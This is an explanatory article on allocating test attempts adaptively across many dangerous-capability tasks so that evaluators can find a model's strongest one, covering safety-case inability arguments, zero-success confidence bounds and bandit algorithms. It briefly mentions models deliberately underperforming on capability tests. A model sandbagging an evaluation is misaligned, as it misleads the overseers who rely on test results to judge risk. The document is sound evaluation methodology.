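# Adaptive allocation of attempts to find a model's most capable dangerous task

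## The problem: many dangerous tasks, few attempts, one maximum

Adaptive allocation is a way of testing an AI model on a list of tasks, in which evaluators use the results so far to choose which task the model attempts next. It is most useful when attempts are expensive and one task may matter more than all the others combined, as in dangerous-capability evaluations. In these evaluations, a developer or government institute gives a model tasks whose completion would suggest that it could help someone do serious harm, such as finding a flaw in software and writing code to exploit it. The model's output varies from run to run, so it attempts each task several times, and a program or human expert marks each run as a success or failure. An attacker could use the model for whatever it does best, so the evaluators need to find the highest success rate on any single task, without knowing beforehand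 which task has it.

### How a low score becomes a safety argument

When a model rarely or never succeeds at dangerous tasks, its developer can argue that it is safe to release because it lacks the ability to do the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument in full for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for years.

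The top-level claim in their template is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The next level lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, someone with technical skills but no security training uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Developers need to examine only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model which cannot manage simple attacks is unlikely to manage hard ones. Each risk model has proxy tasks, which here are capture-the-flag challenges. These require recovering a hidden string from a target system, so a program can check the answer. The threshold is the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice, and the model must not raise the non-expert to that level. The bottom level contains the test results, along with evidence that the evaluators drew out the model's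 full ability through good prompts, tools and further training, and that the model did not underperform on purpose.

Goemans and colleagues list ways the argument can fail. Evaluators may have a commercial reason to choose tasks that the model does badly, and a total score over a suite of tasks may not capture everything the model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute, which co-wrote the cyber template, comments in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe, and that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. Cyber security scores have risen a long way since 2024. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. For frontier models, the cyber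 template now mainly illustrates the form of the argument, which applies equally to other dangers.

### Why an average can hide the task that matters

The template's thresholds apply to the score on a whole suite. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time at one task and never succeeds at nineteen others. Its average score is 1%, which makes the model look incapable, but an attacker who picks the right task and tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

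An agent's success rate can vary widely from task to task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes eight baseline runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent succeeded in 19.5% of runs overall, but it never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. The overall rate was therefore a poor guide to how the agent did on any particular task. These were ordinary programming problems, and results on a list of dangerous tasks could be more or less uneven.

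The list has K tasks. An attempt is one run of the model on one task, and the success rate p_i is the probability that an attempt at task i succeeds under fixed test conditions. The true maximum, p*, is the largest of these K rates, and the task that has it is the most capable task. Evaluators choose a threshold, γ, at which a success rate counts as a dangerous capability. An inability claim is the claim that no task on the list reaches this threshold, or p* < γ. Under equal allocation, every task receives the same number of attempts, fixed in advance.

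The words "under fixed test conditions" matter because a model's success rate depends on what the evaluators let it use. The AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated networks with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. The institute points out that evaluators may underestimate a model if the limit is too low, and may pay for tokens that achieve nothing if it is too high. Larger budgets also make each attempt more expensive, so evaluators can afford fewer attempts.

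### Bandit problems

Choosing where to spend attempts is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates and must decide before each pull which one to play. Papers on the subject call each option an arm. In the best-known version, the gambler wants to have as much money as possible by the end of the night, so a good strategy settles fairly soon on the machine that looks best and returns to the others only occasionally.

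The evaluator's goal is to identify, by the time the attempts run out, the dangerous task the model performs best, so a success during testing is useful only for the information it provides. Researchers call this goal best-arm identification. It calls for more attempts on the leading task's close rivals than a gambler maximizing winnings would make, because a rival with few attempts so far may turn out to be the one the model performs better.

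*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes dangerous-capability testing in almost these terms. The evaluator repeatedly picks one milestone of a long task, observes a success or failure, and may use earlier results to choose the next milestone and decide when to stop. But a model has to pass the milestones in order, so the paper bounds its chance of completing the whole chain rather than its best success rate on a list of separate tasks.

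### What a run of failures establishes

Suppose that a model fails all n of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and the success rate is p, the probability of that record is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator can reject any rate that makes the record less likely than some small error probability δ. The largest rate that survives, U, solves (1 − U)^n = δ, which gives

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

This is the exact one-sided upper confidence bound. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives it in the same way for software that reads financial documents, with an error in place of a success. For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation doctors know as the rule of three. The standard reference is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities,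 with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), they stressed that seeing no events does not show that there is no risk.

| Attempts, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 75 | 3.9% | 4% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Twenty straight failures are thus compatible with a success rate of 13.9%. It takes 29 failures to bring the bound below 10% and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

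Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used the same arithmetic to work out which safety claims a test with no harmful outputs can support. Red-teaming means attacking a model to see whether it misbehaves. A model that produces harmful output 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of producing none across 299 prompts. For a rate of 0.1%, the same assurance takes roughly 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

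Kaur also asked how far a clean record should move someone undecided between a rate p and half that rate. The answer is the probability of the record under p divided by its probability under p/2, which for n prompts is ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n. With 520 prompts and p = 1%, the clean record is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. With p = 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is very weak evidence. Kaur concludes that present benchmarks are adequate for common harms but fall short by orders of magnitude for rare ones.

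A threshold of 10% per attempt is at the easy end of this range, and a few dozen attempts would be enough for a single task. The difficulty is the number of tasks, since 29 attempts on each of twenty tasks already adds up to 580.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent, and it is easy to overcount independent attempts. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Prompts that share a template cause a milder version of this problem. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the effective sample is smaller than the nominal one by a factor of 1.9. Repeated attempts at one task are closer to independent if nothing carries over from one to the next.

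Even many independent failures may be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the test is poor at eliciting it. Kaur therefore recommends running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. If the reference model usually fails too, a failure by the model under test is almost no evidence that it lacks the capability.

### How many attempts developers make

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, searched documents from eight AI developers, dated between January 2025 and August 2026, for results of zero or nearly zero. Three of the results came with a usable count:

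- OpenAI reported no success in 10 runs of one task for o3-mini. The task involved AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins.
- Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four reverse-engineering challenges, with 30 tries at each.
- Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of 13 challenges from Hack the Box, a training platform for hackers, with 5 to 30 tries depending on complexity.

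The claims Singh selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator, and the search found no suitable document from Mistral. Singh favoured each developer's earliest qualifying document, so the audit does not measure general practice. The three reports with counts all date from the first half of 2025.

Some of these records are much stronger evidence than others. If the attempts were independent, OpenAI's ten failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 25.9%. Thirty failures at one of Anthropic's challenges lower that bound to 9.5%. For the Gemini challenges, the bound could be between 9.5% and 45.1%, depending on the number of attempts at each challenge.

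Google DeepMind has since reported using more attempts. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 200 attempts per cyber challenge, depending on the model and difficulty, and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. The company raised the number for newer models to get a better signal on difficult tasks where success is unlikely. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of 13 new ones that simulate complete attacks, and the company judged that the model had not reached its critical capability level for cyber risk. If each new challenge also received 75 attempts, the failures imply a success rate of at most 3.9% on each.

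Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. This suits a search for signs of capability, but it discards the success rate, so a model that succeeds once in 75 attempts counts the same as one that succeeds 60 times. The number of attempts depends on the model and the difficulty of the challenge, which evaluators can judge before testing starts. An adaptive rule would also use the results of earlier attempts.

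### A running example

Consider an evaluation with 20 tasks and enough money for 400 attempts. One task has a true success rate of 20%, four have a rate of 5% and fifteen have a rate of 1%. The threshold is 10% and the permitted error probability is 5%. The average rate is 2.75%, well under the threshold, but the inability claim is false because one task exceeds it. The evaluator knows none of these rates. Equal allocation gives each task 20 attempts, with these prospects:

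| True success rate | Number of tasks | Expected successes per task | Chance of no success on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 4 | 1 | 35.8% |
| 1% | 15 | 0.2 | 81.8% |

The most capable task will almost certainly show some success, but proving that its rate is above the threshold is harder. With 20 attempts, the one-sided 95% lower bound exceeds 10% only if there are at least five successes, and a task with a true rate of 20% produces that many only 37% of the time. Even 37% is optimistic, because it assumes the evaluator picked out the task before seeing any results. The evaluator also can't rule out the weak tasks. About 14 of the 20 tasks will finish with no successes, which is still compatible with a true rate of 13.9% for each.

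Meanwhile, the fifteen weakest tasks use 300 of the 400 attempts. Moving 80 of those to the most capable task would give it 100 attempts, and 20 successes in 100 would put the lower bound at about 13.7%, comfortably above the threshold. The evaluator's difficulty is identifying that task while there are still attempts left to move.

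## Algorithms that choose which task to attempt next

An adaptive evaluation needs a rule for choosing the next task, a rule for stopping, and a rule for naming the most capable task at the end. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) distinguishes two versions of the problem. With a fixed budget, the evaluator sets the number of attempts in advance and tries to minimize the probability of naming the wrong task. With fixed confidence, the evaluator sets a permitted error probability δ and tries to meet it in as few attempts as possible on average. The evaluator in the running example has a fixed budget of 400 attempts. An evaluator who had to be 95% sure of the answer would have to keep testing until the evidence was strong enough, however many attempts that took.

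### Why rules built to collect successes fall short

The two best-known bandit rules are meant for the gambler. Under an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, the gambler takes each arm's observed rate, adds an allowance that shrinks as that arm is played more, and plays the arm with the highest total. Under Thompson sampling, the gambler keeps a probability distribution for each arm's true rate, draws one value at random from each, and plays the arm with the highest draw.

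How rarely the gambler ends up playing the weaker arms follows from a classic result that Kaufmann, in *The information complexity of best-arm identification*, sets out. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which measures how much evidence an average attempt gives against the rate q when the true rate is p. Over a long run of T attempts, the best reward-collecting rules give an arm with rate p_i only about ln T / d(p_i, p*) attempts. Raising T from 400 to 4,000 raises ln T from 6.0 to 8.3, so ten times the budget buys each rival only 38% more attempts. Nearly all the rest go to the leader, whose rate the gambler already knows well.

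This is a poor way to identify the best arm. In *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010) point out that under any rule that gives the other arms so few attempts, the expected shortfall of the arm finally chosen shrinks no faster than a power of the budget. Better rules make it shrink exponentially. Their modified UCB uses a much larger allowance, which grows with the budget instead of its logarithm. The right size depends on the tasks' gaps, which the evaluator doesn't know. A task's gap is the difference between the true maximum and its own success rate. If the allowance is too small, a best arm with an unlucky start gets no further attempts.

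Thompson sampling has the same problem. Once the distributions give one task a 95% chance of being the best, the evaluator tests a different task only about once in 20 attempts. Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, measured the effect on five simulated arms with success rates from 10% to 50%. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more attempts than Russo's modified version to become 95% confident of the best arm, and over 250% more to become 99% confident.

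### Elimination in rounds

The simplest fixed-budget methods test all the surviving tasks equally, drop the worst and repeat. Audibert and colleagues proposed one called successive rejects. The evaluator supplies the number of tasks K and the budget n, and the method has no other settings. There are K − 1 phases, and by the end of phase k every surviving task has had

n_k = ⌈(n − K) / (L(K + 1 − k))⌉ attempts, where L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

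The evaluator then drops the task with the lowest observed rate, breaking ties at random, and names the last remaining task as the model's most capable. With 20 tasks and 400 attempts, every task gets at least 7 attempts and the last two get 62 each.

Audibert and colleagues proved that the probability of error is at most

(K(K − 1)/2) · exp(−(n − K) / (L·H₂)).

Here H₂ measures difficulty. With the tasks ranked from smallest gap to largest, it is the largest value of a task's rank divided by the square of its gap. In the running example H₂ is about 554, and the formula gives a "probability" of 152, which guarantees nothing. Bringing the bound under 5% takes about 14,200 attempts. The method performs far better than the bound suggests. The bound is loose because its proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which treats outcomes as equally noisy whether the success rate is 1% or 50%. Still,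 an evaluator with only a few hundred attempts can't cite the theorem as assurance.

Sequential halving drops half the tasks at a time. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced it along with a second algorithm for fixed confidence, and proved that the attempts required are close to the theoretical minimum, apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly. The inputs are again the number of tasks and the budget:

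```
Input: K tasks and a budget of B attempts
S = all K tasks
R = log2(K), rounded up
repeat R times:
    m = B / (R × number of tasks in S), rounded down
    attempt every task in S m times
    rank the tasks in S by success rate over all attempts so far
    S = the better half of S, rounded up, with ties broken at random
Output: the one task left in S
```

For 20 tasks, log2(20) is 4.3, so there are five rounds of about 80 attempts each:

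| Round | Tasks tested | Attempts per task | Running total per surviving task | Chance that a 20% task has no success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 41.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 28 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 26 | 54 | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 2 | 40 | 94 | under 0.001% |

The run uses 398 attempts. A task that survives every round gets 94 of them, compared with 20 under equal allocation. The evaluator can therefore expect about 19 successes on the most capable task instead of 4, which allows a much better estimate of its success rate. The last round splits its attempts evenly between two finalists. This is sensible because, according to Audibert and colleagues, equal allocation is the best way to compare two arms with a fixed budget.

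Sequential halving also suits slow tests, such as cyber challenges where one attempt takes hours. The evaluator decides which tasks to drop only at the end of each round, so all 80 attempts in a round can run in parallel. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) adapts the method to attempts that come in batches.

Both methods require the evaluator to know the budget beforehand. If the money runs out in round three, several tasks are still in contention. If more money arrives later, the early rounds will have been shorter than they should have been. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes a variant that doesn't require a known budget. The evaluator completes the shortest possible run of sequential halving, then starts again with all the tasks, and repeats this until the money runs out. The estimates include the results of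 every earlier run.

### Early elimination when successes are rare

The first round of sequential halving permanently eliminates tasks after four attempts each, which is too few to learn much about a task with a 20% success rate. In the running example, on average only about two of the 20 tasks have any success in that round. Ten tasks advance, so about eight of them are chosen at random from the roughly eighteen tied at zero.

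The most capable task fails all four attempts with probability 0.8⁴ = 41%. Its chance in the lottery depends on how many other tasks succeeded. A task with a 5% success rate succeeds at least once in four attempts with probability 18.5%, and a task with a 1% rate does so with probability 3.9%, so on average 1.3 of the other 19 tasks succeed. If S of them succeed, 10 − S places are left for 20 − S tied tasks, and the most capable task is dropped with probability 10/(20 − S). Averaged over S, this is 53.8%. The probability of dropping the most capable task in the first round is therefore 0.410 × 0.538, or 22%.

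So sequential halving can select the right task at most 78% of the time in this example. Equal allocation, with 20 attempts per task and ties broken at random, selects it 81% of the time. Halving gives a far more precise estimate for the task it selects, but a somewhat greater risk of selecting the wrong one. The comparison would come out differently with higher success rates or a larger budget, because the problem is that round one produces so few successes.

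Successive rejects drops tasks more gradually. Because of rounding, its first three phases all end after the same 7 attempts per task, so the evaluator drops three tasks at once. The most capable task fails all seven attempts with probability 21%. When it does, it is among the three dropped about 17% of the time, so the overall chance of losing it at this point is about 3.6%. The total risk is higher because the evaluator drops more tasks soon afterwards, but a capable task that has failed by chance usually gets a few more attempts before it is dropped.

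An evaluator who prefers sequential halving can lengthen its first round. Suppose every task gets 10 attempts at the start and the remaining 200 are divided equally among the other four rounds. The chance of eliminating the most capable task in round one falls from 22% to about 6%. A task that survives to the end now gets 66 attempts instead of 94, which is still more than three times as many as under equal allocation. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar warm-up phase in its methods for human evaluation of translation systems. The arms in those methods are models instead of tasks, and evaluators score each model on the same first few items before the adaptive part begins.

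Another idea is to keep every task that ties with the last one to qualify, but this would usually eliminate no tasks. The tenth-place task has no successes unless the model has succeeded at least once on ten tasks, so every other task with no successes ties with it and is kept. Even after 20 attempts per task, the model will have succeeded on only about six tasks on average. The evaluator would therefore usually divide the whole budget equally among all 20 tasks.

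The most cautious method, successive elimination, keeps a confidence interval for every task and drops a task only when its upper limit falls below the leader's lower limit. The University of Washington's *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits, Pure Exploration* lecture notes explain that, with suitably wide intervals, the best task stays in contention throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. In this example, the method has the same drawback as keeping ties. After 20 attempts each, a task with no success has a 95% upper bound of 13.9%, and a leader with four successes has a lower bound of 7.1%. These intervals overlap, and they would have to be wider still to stay valid for 20 tasks under repeated checking. The evaluator would therefore usually eliminate nothing before the 400 attempts ran out.

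Accepting a good task instead of the best one doesn't help much either. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) proves that sequential halving needs far fewer attempts than the original analysis suggested when any task close enough to the best is acceptable. But in the running example, the second-best tasks succeed 5% of the time, below the 10% threshold, so choosing one of them would miss the dangerous capability.

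### Comparing the leader with its closest challenger

An evaluator can also avoid the problem by never eliminating a task. LUCB, which stands for lower and upper confidence bounds, is a fixed-confidence method of this kind. Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012), in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, designed it to find the best several arms, and it becomes simpler when there is only one to find. The evaluator supplies the tasks, the error probability δ and a tolerance ε, which is how far below the true maximum the selected task may fall. The steps are:

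1. Attempt every task once.
2. Put an interval around each task's observed rate, extending √(ln(1.25·K·t⁴/δ) / (2u)) on both sides, where u is the number of attempts at that task and t is the number of the current round.
3. Take the task with the highest observed rate as the leader. Among the others, take the one whose interval reaches highest as the challenger.
4. If the challenger's upper limit is less than ε above the leader's lower limit, stop and name the leader. Otherwise, attempt both tasks once and return to step 2.

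When LUCB stops, the selected task is within ε of the true maximum with probability at least 1 − δ. An unlucky start does little lasting harm, because among tasks with no successes, the one with the fewest attempts has the widest interval and becomes the challenger, so the evaluator works through them in turn. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues point out that elimination methods can waste many attempts after wrongly eliminating a task, because the remaining tasks may be hard to separate. Under LUCB, the evaluator rejects tasks only at the end.

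LUCB's weakness in dangerous-capability testing is its wide confidence intervals. After 400 attempts across 20 tasks, with δ = 5%, the interval for a task with 100 attempts extends 37 percentage points each way. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 5% one would take well over 2,000 attempts at each task. The intervals are wide because LUCB, like successive rejects, relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for outcomes varying much less when successes are rare.

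Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, replaced these intervals with ones based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in a method called KL-LUCB. The upper limit for a task with observed rate p̂ after u attempts is the largest q for which u·d(p̂, q) ≤ β, where β is a threshold that depends on δ and on how long the test has run. With no successes, the limit is 1 − e^(−β/u). When β = ln(1/δ), this equals the bound for a run of failures, 1 − δ^(1/u), but LUCB needs a larger β because all its intervals must hold at every step. For the same error allowance as before, the upper limit after 100 straight failures is 24%, compared with 37% for the earlier intervals. The paper also compared methods that test all surviving tasks equally with methods like LUCB that choose which to sample, and found strong evidence in favour of methods that choose.

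Even with better intervals, LUCB may use up the budget before it stops. The evaluator can still name the leader, but without the guarantee. Each choice also depends on the last result, so at most two attempts can run at once. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018), in *Exploring k out of Top ρ Fraction of Arms in Stochastic Bandits*, note that rules based on confidence bounds do well in most situations because they take advantage of large gaps, but in the worst case they can need more attempts than the theoretical minimum by a logarithmic factor.

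### Tracking an optimal allocation

An evaluator who already knew all the success rates could calculate the ideal share of attempts for each task. Garivier and Kaufmann worked out these shares for the fixed-confidence problem and built a method, Track-and-Stop, that estimates them during the test.

Their calculation starts from the ways in which the evaluator could be wrong. To confuse the most capable task with a rival i, the evaluator would have to believe that the two have the same rate. The belief that best fits the data is the weighted average m_i = (w₁p* + w_i·p_i)/(w₁ + w_i), where w₁ and w_i are the two tasks' shares of the attempts. The evidence against this belief grows, for each attempt in the whole test, by

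w₁·d(p*, m_i) + w_i·d(p_i, m_i).

The rival with the smallest value is most likely to cause an error, so the ideal shares make the smallest value as large as possible. This happens when all rivals have equal values. A weak task then needs only a small share of the attempts, because each failure on it is strong evidence that it doesn't match the leader.

Applied to the running example, the formula gives the following division of 400 attempts:

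| True success rate | Number of tasks | Ideal share per task | Attempts per task | Attempts for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 16.8% | 67 | 67 |
| 5% | 4 | 7.9% | 32 | 127 |
| 1% | 15 | 3.4% | 14 | 206 |

The fifteen weakest tasks still use half the budget because there are so many of them. The most capable task gets 67 attempts, more than three times its number under equal allocation but fewer than the 94 it can get from sequential halving. In some problems, the runner-up needs more attempts than the leader. For three arms with rates of 50%, 10% and 2%, Garivier and Kaufmann calculated ideal shares of 39%, 42% and 19%.

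The evaluator can't use these shares directly, as they depend on the rates that the test is meant to find. Track-and-Stop takes the tasks and δ as inputs and repeats these steps, where t is the number of attempts so far:

1. Estimate every success rate from the results and calculate the ideal shares as if the estimates were correct.
2. If any task has had fewer than √t − K/2 attempts, attempt the one with the fewest. Otherwise, attempt the task that is furthest behind its ideal share.
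3. For each rival, calculate the evidence that the leader really is better, using the same formula with the observed rates and the actual numbers of attempts in place of the true rates and shares.
4. Stop and name the leader when the smallest of these values exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ).

Step 2 forces some attempts because bad early estimates can otherwise make the evaluator abandon a good task permanently. Garivier and Kaufmann found that forced attempts are rarely useful but sometimes essential. For example, when the second- and third-best arms have equal rates, as in the running example, there is some chance that the test never ends without forced attempts. With 20 tasks, however, √t − K/2 is negative until t reaches 100, so forced attempts give no protection in the first quarter of the budget, when the estimates are least accurate. By the end of the 400 attempts, they guarantee each task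 only about nine attempts.

Garivier and Kaufmann proved that the expected number of attempts approaches the theoretical minimum as δ approaches zero. This result applies to very strict error limits and long tests. Russo quotes an old complaint by the statistician Herman Chernoff, whose work inspired the stopping rule, that designs of this type treat an estimate from a few observations as being as reliable as one from many. For example, an evaluator who has seen one success in four attempts at a task will divide up further attempts as if its success rate were 25%, although the true rate could easily be 5%.

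The stopping rule would also require far more attempts than the running example's budget of 400. Even if the evaluator used the ideal shares from the start, the evidence after 400 attempts would be about 2.2, and the stopping threshold would be 12.6. Reaching the threshold would take roughly 2,600 attempts. Garivier and Kaufmann report that a much lower threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/δ), was still conservative in their simulations, though they had not proved it valid. Using it would shorten the test to roughly 900 attempts, still more than twice the budget.

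The theory for fixed budgets is less complete. *Worst-Case Optimal Multi-Armed Gaussian Best Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget* (2023) reviews the search for an optimal fixed-budget rule and describes questions that remained open.

Track-and-Stop also has to recalculate the ideal shares repeatedly. Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events*, found this too slow for online advertising, where a site shows each advertisement to huge numbers of people and only about one in a thousand clicks. Nearly every result is an uninformative zero, yet each requires another calculation. Their approximation ran 6 to 12 times faster but needed 1% to 13% more samples. A dangerous-capability evaluator would rarely want to run more attempts to save calculation time, because the calculation is quick with 20 tasks and an attempt by a model costs far more than showing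 an advertisement.

### Top-two Thompson sampling

Russo's modified version of Thompson sampling forces the evaluator to spend part of the budget on alternatives to the leader. The inputs are the tasks, a prior distribution for each success rate, and a number between 0 and 1 that Russo calls β and usually sets at one half. (It has nothing to do with the threshold β in KL-LUCB.) For each attempt, the evaluator follows these steps:

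1. Draw a possible success rate for every task from its current distribution, and note which task has the highest draw.
2. With probability β, attempt that task.
3. Otherwise, keep making new sets of draws until a different task comes out highest, and attempt that one.
4. Update the distribution of the task just attempted.

When β is one half, half the attempts go to the most capable task in the long run. The rest go mainly to the tasks that are hardest to tell apart from it, because those are most likely to come out highest in step 3. In Russo's five-arm experiment, most of the other half went to the arm with a 40% success rate, the closest to the best arm's 50%. The method produces this division without anyone calculating the ideal shares. Russo proved that the total probability assigned to wrong answers shrinks exponentially, and that when β is one half, the exponent is at least half the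 best possible.

Suppose each attempt either succeeds or fails, and the evaluator starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the distribution for the task's success rate is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f. If the first four attempts at a task fail, there is still a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance that its true success rate is above 20%. Sequential halving could have dropped the task by then. With this method, the task stays in the draws, and the evaluator is likely to return to it.

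Top-two Thompson sampling, a rule for choosing tasks, fits either version of the problem. The evaluator can stop when the budget is spent, without having known its size in advance, and name the task most likely to be the best. Or the evaluator can continue until one task's probability of being best passes a chosen level, as Russo did in the experiments. That probability depends on the prior. If the evaluator had started with a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which has an average of 5%, the same four failures would leave a 0.6% chance, instead of 33%, of a rate above 20%. Both priors are defensible for a list of dangerous tasks on which the model mostly fails, and after only a few attempts per task, the choice between them can matter more than the results.

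## How many attempts adaptive allocation saves

The saving depends mainly on how the model's success rates vary across tasks. Adaptive allocation saves the most attempts when two tasks have similar success rates and the rest have far lower ones, because the evaluator can stop testing the rest and use those attempts on the top two. It saves much less when all the other tasks are about equally far below the top one, or when the budget allows only a few attempts per task.

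### How the gaps determine the saving

The number of attempts needed to tell two tasks apart is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between their success rates. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the work. Under equal allocation, every task has to get as many attempts as the closest contest requires, so the difficulty of the whole list is

H₃ = K/Δ_min²,

where Δ_min is the smallest gap. An adaptive evaluator can ideally give each task only the attempts that its own gap Δ_i requires. The difficulty is then

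H₁ = the sum of 1/Δ_i² over all K tasks,

where the most capable task counts as having the gap Δ_min. The ratio H₃/H₁ is a rough guide to the saving. It is never below 1, and it approaches its maximum of K/2 when two tasks nearly tie and all the others are far behind.

In the running example, H₁ is about 638 and H₃ is about 889, only 1.4 times as large. If one task instead succeeded 20% of the time, a second 15%, and the other eighteen 1%, H₁ would be about 1,300 and H₃ would be 8,000, 6.2 times as large.

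Parupudi and Ghatak (2025), in *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration*, set out the guarantees for different methods side by side. With n attempts in total, the probability of selecting the wrong task is at most

(K − 1) · exp(−n / (2H₃)) for equal allocation, and

3 log₂K · exp(−n / (8H₂ log₂K)) for sequential halving.

H₂ is the measure used earlier for successive rejects. Parupudi and Ghatak conclude that equal allocation is moderately better than either elimination method when all the weaker tasks have the same gap, and that the elimination methods are much better when the top two tasks are close and the rest are far behind. In the running example, which is nearer to the first case, getting the bound below 5% takes about 10,600 attempts with equal allocation, 14,200 with successive rejects and 106,000 with sequential halving.

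But a method with a weaker guarantee may still perform better. In the running example, equal allocation actually needs only a little over 900 attempts to select the right task 95% of the time. Audibert and colleagues simulated a list with equal gaps, where one arm succeeded 50% of the time and the other nineteen succeeded 40% of the time. With about 2,000 attempts, successive rejects chose the wrong arm substantially less often than equal allocation, even though the guarantees favour equal allocation.

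A fairer comparison is possible with a formula in Goldberger (2026), *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*. It gives the rate at which the error probability shrinks for any fixed division of the attempts, so equal allocation can be set against the best division that someone who knew all the success rates could choose. If all outcomes are equally noisy and all the rivals have the same gap, the best division is

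2K / (1 + √(K − 1))²

times as efficient as equal allocation. For 20 tasks that is 1.4, and it stays below 2 however long the list. One strong task far ahead of many equally weak ones might look like the ideal case for adaptive allocation, but the saving is modest because the evaluator still has to rule out every weak task.

### Why low success rates need a different measure

Outcomes vary less when successes are rare. The Kullback–Leibler divergence d(p, q) accounts for this, but squared gaps and Hoeffding's inequality do not. The divergence is always at least 2(p − q)², and Audibert and colleagues show that it is at most (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). When q is 50%, the upper limit is 4(p − q)², so 2(p − q)² is within a factor of two of the divergence. When q is 1%, the upper limit is about 101(p − q)², so the squared gap can greatly understate the evidence.

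The effect is large for a pair of tasks with rates p and q. After n attempts at each, the probability that the weaker task is level or ahead is at most

(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))^(2n).

Bringing this below 5% takes about 1,200 attempts per task for rates of 50% and 45%, but only about 140 for rates of 6% and 1%. A calculation based on squared gaps gives about 1,200 for both pairs, because the gap in each is five percentage points.

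Low rates also change how much a better allocation can save. The table gives results from Goldberger's formula for four lists of 20 tasks. Each figure is the long-run number of attempts needed under equal allocation divided by the number needed under the best fixed division.

| Success rates | Saving if all outcomes were equally noisy | Saving with the actual noise |
|---|---|---|
| One at 20%, nineteen at 15% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
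| One at 20%, nineteen at 1% | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Running example: one at 20%, four at 5%, fifteen at 1% | 2.0 times | 3.0 times |
| One at 20%, one at 15%, eighteen at 1% | 7.6 times | 9.1 times |

The saving is larger with the actual noise because a very weak task needs few attempts, so the evaluator can move more of the budget to the leading task and the tasks closest to it.

### How much of the saving survives a small budget

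The figures in the table are for a large budget and an evaluator who already knows the success rates. The saving is smaller in the running example, which has only 400 attempts. An evaluator who used the ideal shares calculated earlier for Track-and-Stop would select the right task about 94% of the time, compared with 81% for equal allocation. Equal allocation would need about 870 attempts to reach 94%, so the ideal shares save a little over half of the attempts.

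An evaluator who doesn't know the rates can't count on the full saving. Goldberger proved that, with three or more tasks, every adaptive method has some list on which its error probability shrinks more slowly than under the best fixed division for that list. It shrinks more slowly by a factor of at least 1 + ln(K)/8 for K tasks, or 1.37 for 20 tasks.

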